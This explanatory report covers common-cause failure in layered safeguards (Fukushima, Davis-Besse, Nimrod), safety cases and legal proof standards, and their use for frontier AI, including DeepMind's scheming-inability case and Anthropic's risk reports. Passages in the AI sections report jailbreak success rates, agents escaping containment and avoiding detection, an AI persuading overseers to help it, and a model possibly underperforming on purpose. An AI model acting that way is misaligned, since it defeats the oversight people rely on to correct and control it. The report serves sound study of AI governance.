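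Defenders of the industry leave out Chernobyl, because Western regulators would not have licensed its design, and early reactors such as Fermi 1 near Detroit, which they consider poor guides to modern ones. Critics reply that engineers considered those reactors safe enough when they switched them on. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, but they can't count as three independent observations in a statistical test, because the same tsunami disabled the safeguards of all three.

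The choice matters less for testing the lowest estimates. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the chance of three or more separate accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would be about 0.1%, so that figure isn't credible as a worldwide average. With Rasmussen's one in 20,000, the chance would be about 8%, which isn't low enough to reject his estimate. The comparison is also a little unfair to the analysts, because they calculated risks for particular plants, and many of their studies covered only equipment failures and human errors inside the plant, leaving out earthquakes and floods.

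### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's east coast. The three running reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel still gave off heat, and the emergency diesel generators started as planned to power the cooling. About 50 minutes later a tsunami some 14 metres high reached the plant, which its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared for a wave of 5.7 metres. The water flooded generators, electrical panels and some of the backup batteries, many of them in basements. Over the next few days, the fuel in all three reactors melted.

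Only one of the site's 13 emergency generators could still supply power. It needed no seawater for cooling and stood on higher ground, and it kept reactors 5 and 6 safe. A single wave disabled the other twelve, so their failures were not independent. If they had been, and each generator had a one in 100 chance of failing, the chance of losing all twelve would have been one in 10^24.

Like the generators, the institutions that should have checked each other failed for a shared reason. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The company asked for more research instead of building defences, and it gave the figure to the regulator only four days before the disaster. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 an investigation commissioned by Japan's parliament called the accident "profoundly manmade" and blamed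 collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

### Institutions as layers

A governance system has layers made of people and legal powers. Each layer can stop some harms that the others miss, but each has its own weakness.

| Layer | What it can do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Keep an unsafe design from starting | Officials rely on the applicant's own tests |
| Separation of powers | Let one branch of government block another | One party controls both branches |
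| Inspection | Find faults in a running system | Inspectors see only what the operator shows them |
| Whistleblowing | Bring hidden facts to outsiders | The employer finds out who reported |
| Liability | Give owners a financial reason to be careful | The damage exceeds what they can pay |
| Shutdown authority | Stop a dangerous system | Officials fear the cost of using it |

Suppose an inspector, an auditor and a safety board each miss a dangerous fault one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in 1,000. But if a fifth of each one's misses (β = 0.2) happen because all three read the same false report from the operator, the beta-factor formula gives about a one in 49 chance that all three miss it. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured β for institutions.

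The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident partly because its safeguards relied on the same information. In 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to close the plant by the end of the year so that the reactor's lid could be checked for cracks. The owner supplied false information about earlier inspections, and the NRC let the plant run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The false information had weakened both inspection and the NRC's shutdown authority. The NRC's inspector general found that concern about the owner's costs had also strongly influenced the delay.

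Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and it can disable several safeguards at once. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an engineer who had inspected a reactor at Fukushima for General Electric, told Japanese officials that TEPCO had concealed damage. The officials passed his name to TEPCO, and the public heard about the cover-up only two years later. An employee who expects this treatment has good reason to keep quiet, so a captured regulator weakens whistleblowing as well as inspection. Liability didn't make up for these failures, because TEPCO couldn't pay the compensation it owed after the 2011 disaster and the Japanese government had to rescue it.

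A single funder can have a similar effect. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, more than half of it for non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Banks, investors and credit-rating agencies each judged Enron for themselves, but they all relied on those accounts.

In *Federalist No. 51* (1788), James Madison argued that members of each branch of government should depend as little as possible on the other branches for their pay and appointment. He didn't foresee modern political parties. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in 2006 that the US Congress and president check each other mainly when different parties control them, so one election result can weaken that check even though the constitution keeps the branches formally separate.

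Inspectors can also be too separate from the industry they inspect. One who has never worked in it and accepts none of its data may not know enough to find a fault. As a practical compromise, inspectors can use the operator's data but take some measurements of their own, as IAEA inspectors do when they open containers of plutonium.

### When another safeguard adds danger

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have serious accidents, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and trouble spreads too fast for people to stop it. Each safeguard added to such a system brings more parts that can interact. At the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor, a metal plate that the designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

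The political scientist Scott Sagan described similar cases from the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In January 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. One purpose of such flights was to watch the radar station, so that commanders who lost contact with it could tell a technical fault from a Soviet attack. If the plane had hit the station and a bomb had exploded, the accident would have looked very much like an attack.

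Suppose each safeguard misses a danger once in 100 demands and has a one in 100,000 chance of itself causing an accident. Even if the misses are independent, adding a fourth safeguard to three raises the total risk from about 31 in a million to about 40 in a million.

People also relax when they know somebody else is checking. Sagan warned in a 2004 article that extra guards at nuclear sites could reduce security for this reason, among others. If a guard working alone misses one intruder in ten, but two guards who rely on each other each miss one in three, the pair misses one in nine, which is slightly worse than the guard working alone.

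Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which had few serious accidents despite their complexity. They credited overlapping checks, constant training, and a culture in which junior staff could challenge a decision. Sagan doubted that the military organisations he studied learned so well from their mistakes, partly because people had reasons to hide them.

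Three Mile Island is evidence for both sides. Operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. But the containment building kept in nearly all of the most dangerous radioactive material. A thick concrete wall works even when operators misread their instruments, and it adds few new interactions. Perrow's argument is stronger against a safeguard that depends on the same power supply, alarms and staff as the system it protects.

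### Layered safeguards for AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, concludes that defence in depth may be needed because every current AI safeguard has flaws. This approach layers technical, organisational and social measures. A company might train an AI model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for misuse. Governments might separately control the materials needed for a biological attack. The report compares this with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is completely effective but which together greatly reduce infection. Bengio and colleagues expect layers to help mainly with accidents, malfunctions and deliberate misuse, and less with broad social effects.

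The evidence they cite is mixed. They describe filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, and report that developers have made their AI models harder to attack. But attackers still succeeded at a high rate. The *Second Key Update* (2025), an earlier edition by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, reported that skilled attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. The most resistant AI model in Gray Swan's November 2026 competition did much better, though the tests differed.

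These success rates don't show whether the safeguards fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether techniques for making AI models pursue the aims people intend, known as alignment techniques, might share failures. For example, if a company uses one AI model to write code and a copy of it to review the code, the copy may miss the original's mistakes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) therefore recommends spreading safeguards over different mechanisms, AI models and organisations. The results from Ron and colleagues suggest that using different AI models helps only if they make different mistakes.

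An AI agent trying to get past its safeguards is itself a common cause of failure, because it has a reason to defeat all of them. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (2026) describes recent cases in which agents escaped containment, as OpenAI's did in July, and tried to avoid detection. According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), Bengio considers cybersecurity and human monitoring necessary but not enough on their own, partly because an AI could persuade a person to help it. Human overseers may be easy to persuade, since Bengio and colleagues note that they often trust an AI system more than they should, which is the kind of complacency Sagan feared.

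The institutional layers around AI companies are still thin. Many companies have published frameworks for what they will do if tests show their models have become dangerous. But Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies follow these frameworks, and no standardised external audits. Unlike the rules for aviation and nuclear power, the frameworks typically set no numerical limit on risk. Some laws now require companies to report incidents, and some governance frameworks protect whistleblowers, but it was too early to judge their effect. Outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose about their safeguards, so an error or omission in a company's account can mislead regulators, investors and the public at the same time.

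## Safety cases and the standards of proof used by regulators

Regulators of older industries also depend on what companies tell them, but they can demand an account that outsiders can check for flaws. Many require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In Britain the practice spread after an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, wanted every operator to explain in writing why its own platform was safe instead of just following a list of rules. The government made this a legal duty in 1992.

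### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, a proof or some other record that supports a claim. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support a larger claim.

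Suppose a gas tank has an emergency valve. When a sensor detects pressure above a set limit, a program signals the valve to close. The operator claims that this system fails at most one in 500 times it is needed. The operator argues that it can fail only if the program doesn't send the signal, if the sensor or valve fails despite being in good condition, or if the valve has seized up since the last inspection. The operator makes a separate claim about each possibility.

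| Claim | Evidence | Adds to the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The program orders the valve to close whenever the reading is above the limit | A machine-checked proof about the compiled code | Nothing, if the proof's assumptions hold |
| A sensor and valve in good condition rarely fail | 3,000 tests without a failure | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| The valve is rarely seized up (**weakest link**) | Monthly inspections, recorded in a signed log | 1 in 1,200 |

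The figure for the tests comes from the rule of three. For the inspections, suppose a valve seizes up once in 50 years on average. If technicians check it every month, a seized valve goes unnoticed for half a month on average, so the chance that it is stuck when needed is 1/24 × 1/50 = 1/1,200. The two figures add up to about one in 545, just inside the target.

The inspections are the least certain part of the argument because the log is evidence only that somebody signed it. If the technicians come only every six months, the valve is stuck 1/4 × 1/50 = 1/200 of the time, and the total rises to one in 167, three times the target. The proof would still be valid, and no number of extra tests on good valves would bring the total back down to the target. None of these figures includes the chance that the argument is flawed.

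### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in flight. It exploded, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped and reached a pipe carrying hot air from the engines, in a compartment with no fire detectors or extinguishers.

The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. The safety case rated the danger of a fire around the hot pipe as tolerable. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and it didn't tell the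 ministry how many remained in either state. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE Systems' reports.

Haddon-Cave found that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief. The manufacturer, the customer and the adviser all shared this assumption, which made it a common cause of failure. The record was also weaker evidence than it looked, because engineers had changed the aircraft, extending the hot-air system in 1979 and hurriedly adding in-flight refuelling in 1982 for the Falklands War. When a hot-air pipe burst in another Nimrod in 2004, nobody re-examined the safety case.

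Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having the people who run the aircraft write them. He also recommended calling them "risk cases", so that the name would no longer imply that the aircraft was safe.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. But one accident can't show how often safety cases work, and there is little systematic evidence. Nancy Leveson reviewed the literature in 2011 and found mostly opinions, with hardly any comparisons of accident rates. She also warned of confirmation bias, since people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues examined three real safety cases and found faulty reasoning in all of them.

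The best-known comparison comes from the US commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high for offshore workers in US waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. Britain required safety cases, while the United States didn't. But Norway, another big producer, didn't require British-style safety cases either, so the figure is better evidence for European regulation in general than for safety cases in particular.

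The US Navy lost 16 submarines to accidents between 1915 and 1963. After losing the last of these, the USS *Thresher*, it set up the SUBSAFE programme, which requires documented evidence for the material, workmanship and testing of every critical part, but not an overall written argument that the submarine is safe. The navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. This record suggests that strict inspection matters more than the form of the safety documents, although submarines also improved in many other ways over the same period.

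### Searching for defeaters

Robin Bloomfield, a longtime safety-case specialist, and the computer scientist John Rushby responded to these criticisms with a method they call Assurance 2.0. Its central idea is the defeater, a specific reason why a claim might be false or the argument might not support it. Writers of a safety case must search for defeaters, record them, and either answer each one or openly accept the remaining risk. The goal is a case so thorough that no credible doubt could change its conclusion.

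In the tank example, one defeater is a power cut, which the operator's list of possible failures left out. The valve needs electricity to close. Engineers could fit a spring that shuts the valve when the power fails, then add a claim and tests for the spring. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe, which gives them a reason to look for evidence that the original authors would rather not find.

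Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose technicians who inspect the valve sign the log 99% of the time, and those who skip the inspection sign it anyway 60% of the time. A signature is weak evidence because it is only 1.65 times as likely after an inspection as after a skipped one. If the valve automatically recorded its own movements, and a record appeared after 99% of inspections and 1% of skipped ones, a record would be 99 times as likely after an inspection.

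This is a sensible remedy for confirmation bias, but no accident statistics show that it works. Reviewers can record only the defeaters they think of, and an organisation that wants a particular answer can dismiss even those.

### What courts and regulators accept as proof

The law has several standards for deciding whether a safety case is good enough. They differ in their wording and in who must supply the evidence.

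| Standard | Used for | Who decides | Who has the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Beyond reasonable doubt" | Criminal convictions | A jury or judge | The prosecution |
| "Reasonable assurance" | US reactor licences | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | The applicant |
| "As low as reasonably practicable" | Industrial risks in Britain | The safety regulator, and a court if there is a dispute | The operator |
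| "Substantial evidence" | Effectiveness of new US drugs | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The drug company |

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrong conviction is ten times as bad as a wrong acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt, p, satisfies

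p > 10 × (1 − p)

which means p must be above 10/11, or about 91%. When a 1982 survey asked US federal judges to put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", the average answer was about 90%. But judges don't give juries a number, and juries don't calculate one.

US reactor licensing requires "reasonable assurance" of safety. In 1976 a US appeals court rejected the argument that this means proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the NRC doesn't equate it with 95% confidence or any other figure. The assurance required can also increase between construction and operation. In 1961 the Supreme Court let construction of the Fermi 1 reactor continue before engineers had settled every safety question, because the owners would need a firmer safety finding to operate it. The reactor had received its operating licence before it partially melted down in 1966.

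Under the British standard, which dates from a 1949 court case, an owner can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose an accident that would kill ten people has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and a new barrier would prevent it for the plant's remaining 30 years. The barrier would save 0.03 lives on average, which is worth £60,000 if officials value preventing a death at £2 million. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the owner has to install a barrier that costs £500,000 but not one that costs £5 million. The law doesn't fix the multiple, so somebody has to judge what it should be.

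The drug standard is the most statistical. The FDA has traditionally wanted two well-controlled trials, each with a result so favourable that a useless drug would produce it at most one time in 40. A useless drug would pass both about one time in 1,600. If a company could run ten trials and submit only the best two, the chance would be about one in 40, so the FDA requires companies to submit them all. The legal name for the drug standard is "substantial evidence", but elsewhere in American law that phrase means only what a reasonable person might accept as adequate, which can be a much lower standard.

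All four count as proof in the legal sense, because an authority accepts them as settling the matter. None is a deduction from axioms, so two careful officials can read the same file and disagree, and later evidence can show that an approved drug is dangerous.

### A case that an AI model cannot scheme

Classical safety cases assume that engineers know what they have built. Lee and colleagues point out that AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that a supplier may later change the model without telling its customers.

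In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that it couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. To do so, they wrote, it would need to be as good at avoiding detection as the most skilled people and have basic situational awareness, such as understanding how its developers monitor it. Their tests indicated that it lacked these abilities. The argument is valid, because if causing severe harm this way requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one can't do it.

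*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They challenged DeepMind's premise that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. Two software failures caused such harm without anyone having to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

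The CrowdStrike example is a good one. Knight Capital's loss is less relevant, because the reviewers defined severe financial harm as more than $1 billion. They had to supply a definition because DeepMind's paper didn't give one. The paper also didn't explain whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

The reviewers found that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked the skills tested, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked dangerous abilities in real use. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out that the model did badly on purpose. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit, but couldn't tell whether Google had used it to make a decision or only published it as research. Bloomfield helped invent Assurance 2.0, the method they used, so the review is better evidence about this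 safety case than about the method's merits.

In other industries, a manufacturer can build its own safety case on the one that comes with a part. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tries to do the same with DeepMind's safety case. Its example is an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp's chief executive wants a Gemini agent to write the robots' software.

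The attempt failed, mainly because DeepMind's argument relied on oversight inside Google, and a customer who buys the AI model doesn't get Google's staff and monitoring. The harms were also on different scales, since RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. DeepMind's case also still had unanswered defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety argument.

The team therefore designed controls for RobotCorp itself, including monitoring of the agent's code and ways to shut down affected systems. They also changed the chief executive's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more controls and evidence. Their draft still had 18 recorded defeaters, many unresolved. For example, its main claim used a target of one in 10,000, and nobody had shown where that number came from. The team recommends that AI developers supply each model with a safety justification that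 states the conditions of use, as makers of industrial components do.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that arguments from inability will work much longer for the most capable models, since OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July 2026.

### Anthropic's risk reports and their reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has the structure of a safety case. Its section on misalignment, the risk that AI models pursue aims their developers don't want, sets out eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. The eight include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the company has considered enough kinds of threat. Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, also reviewed the assessment. Its review may turn up useful objections, but it can't count as independent evidence about Claude.

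The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological misuse after discovering a gap in its automated filters that had lasted eleven months. A safety case written during those months would have relied on a safeguard that was partly missing.

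METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since 2025, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion, partly because of tests it had run itself, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. A weak argument is a problem even when its conclusion is correct, because the company may use the same argument again when the conclusion is false.

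The harder question in the August report was whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research enough to cross a threshold in the company's safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company described its research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

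The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The data can't show whether they had. Brinsa reports that METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on what METR assumed about the difficulty of the test tasks. Cotra notes that in the week of the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing dated 10 November, the company said it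 had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones.

Readers can't check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help competitors move faster. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block its publication, but removed nothing. These reviewers did far more than QinetiQ did for the Nimrod, but they saw only what the company agreed to show them, and no regulator had to approve the result.

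### What the law requires AI developers to show

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Developers who sign the code have to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they release it. They must explain why they consider the model's risks acceptable, what safety margin remains, and under what conditions their reasoning would no longer hold, which makes the report close to a safety case with its defeaters. The code also calls for outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break the underlying rules, but developers don't need its approval before releasing a model.

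California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. They must also follow the framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state. They can be fined for false statements, and the law protects employees who report dangers. But the law doesn't set a maximum risk, so a developer with a lax framework can comply by describing it honestly and following it.

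For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar questioned 24 US-based specialists in early 2025, before California passed its law. The specialists rated voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising of 11 approaches, and mandatory audits and safety standards among the least promising. They were judging political feasibility as well as desirability, so their ratings don't show that audits would be ineffective.

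### Who should have to prove what

When evidence is missing, the side with the burden of proof loses. In 1989, after ten years of work, the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos, which causes fatal lung diseases. The law required the agency to support the ban with "substantial evidence", in the weaker sense of the phrase. In 1991 an appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency hadn't shown that milder measures would be inadequate. If the law had required manufacturers to prove that asbestos was safe, they would almost certainly have lost.

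Under current AI laws, a developer can usually release a model unless somebody finds a reason to stop it. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would reverse this for AI that far surpasses people at most mental tasks. It calls for a ban on developing such systems until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, signed it.

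Supporters argue that drug companies and reactor owners already carry this burden of proof, and that a mistake with superintelligence might be impossible to reverse. By Blackstone's reasoning, if a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as giving up the benefits, developing the technology is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below one in 1,001. No existing test record or safety case comes close to showing that the risk is that low for a system nobody has built.

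Critics reply that such a test can never be met. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that the statement couldn't be turned into workable policy. Researchers can't study how a superintelligence behaves without building one, so a ban on building it would prevent them from collecting the evidence needed to lift the ban. A long delay would also cause harm, such as deaths from diseases that better AI might have helped to cure.

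This objection would defeat a demand for mathematical proof of safety, but the statement asks for scientific consensus, which scientists have reached about untried machines before. Physicists accepted that the Large Hadron Collider wouldn't destroy the Earth partly because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years. Superintelligence has no comparable natural record, so consensus would be much harder to reach.

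Regulators often get around the critics' problem by working in stages. Drug companies test a medicine on animals and then on a few volunteers before they run large trials. This approach could work for AI if the early stages were safe enough, but that is part of what the two sides dispute, because an advanced model might do serious harm during testing. The statement also doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus exists, or how many dissenting scientists would prevent one. All four legal standards name a decision-maker, and a workable ban would need to name one too.

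### Stating uncertainty without a single probability

People on both sides often express the danger as "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that one number can't convey how much an expert doesn't know. In one study, a group of worried experts put the probability at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%.

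Suppose you have seen three sides of a die. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. The chance of a star could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the higher one Plausibility, which is whatever the evidence against it doesn't rule out. The gap between them is ignorance. If C is the weight of evidence for the outcome and N the weight against it, then

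Belief = C, Plausibility = 1 − N, and probability = C / (C + N)

The table uses Lohn's figures for the die and for three imaginary experts on AI catastrophe.

| | C | N | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Worried, no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Worried, very ignorant | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |
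| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |

The two worried experts would both answer "25%" if asked for a probability, although one claims to know everything relevant and the other almost nothing. The last two experts see equally little evidence that a catastrophe will happen and disagree only about how much evidence there is that it won't. Lohn therefore recommends that officials keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

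Combining the answers is harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's weight represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%. If it represents evidence against a catastrophe, the weight on both predicting one is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, the weight on both predicting none is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.29 is the weight on their contradicting each other. One standard method discards the contradiction and gives a Belief and Plausibility of 0.03/0.71, or about 4%. Another treats it as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

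Lohn admits that such different results are an important shortcoming, and that the experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable. But the method makes it easier to see how the burden of proof affects decisions when little is known. Take the expert with a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 99.85%. If officials must prove danger before they can stop a project, a Belief of 0.05% gives them almost no support. If the developer must prove safety, it first has to lower the 99.85%. The project would go ahead under the first rule and stop under the second, even if everyone accepted the same numbers.
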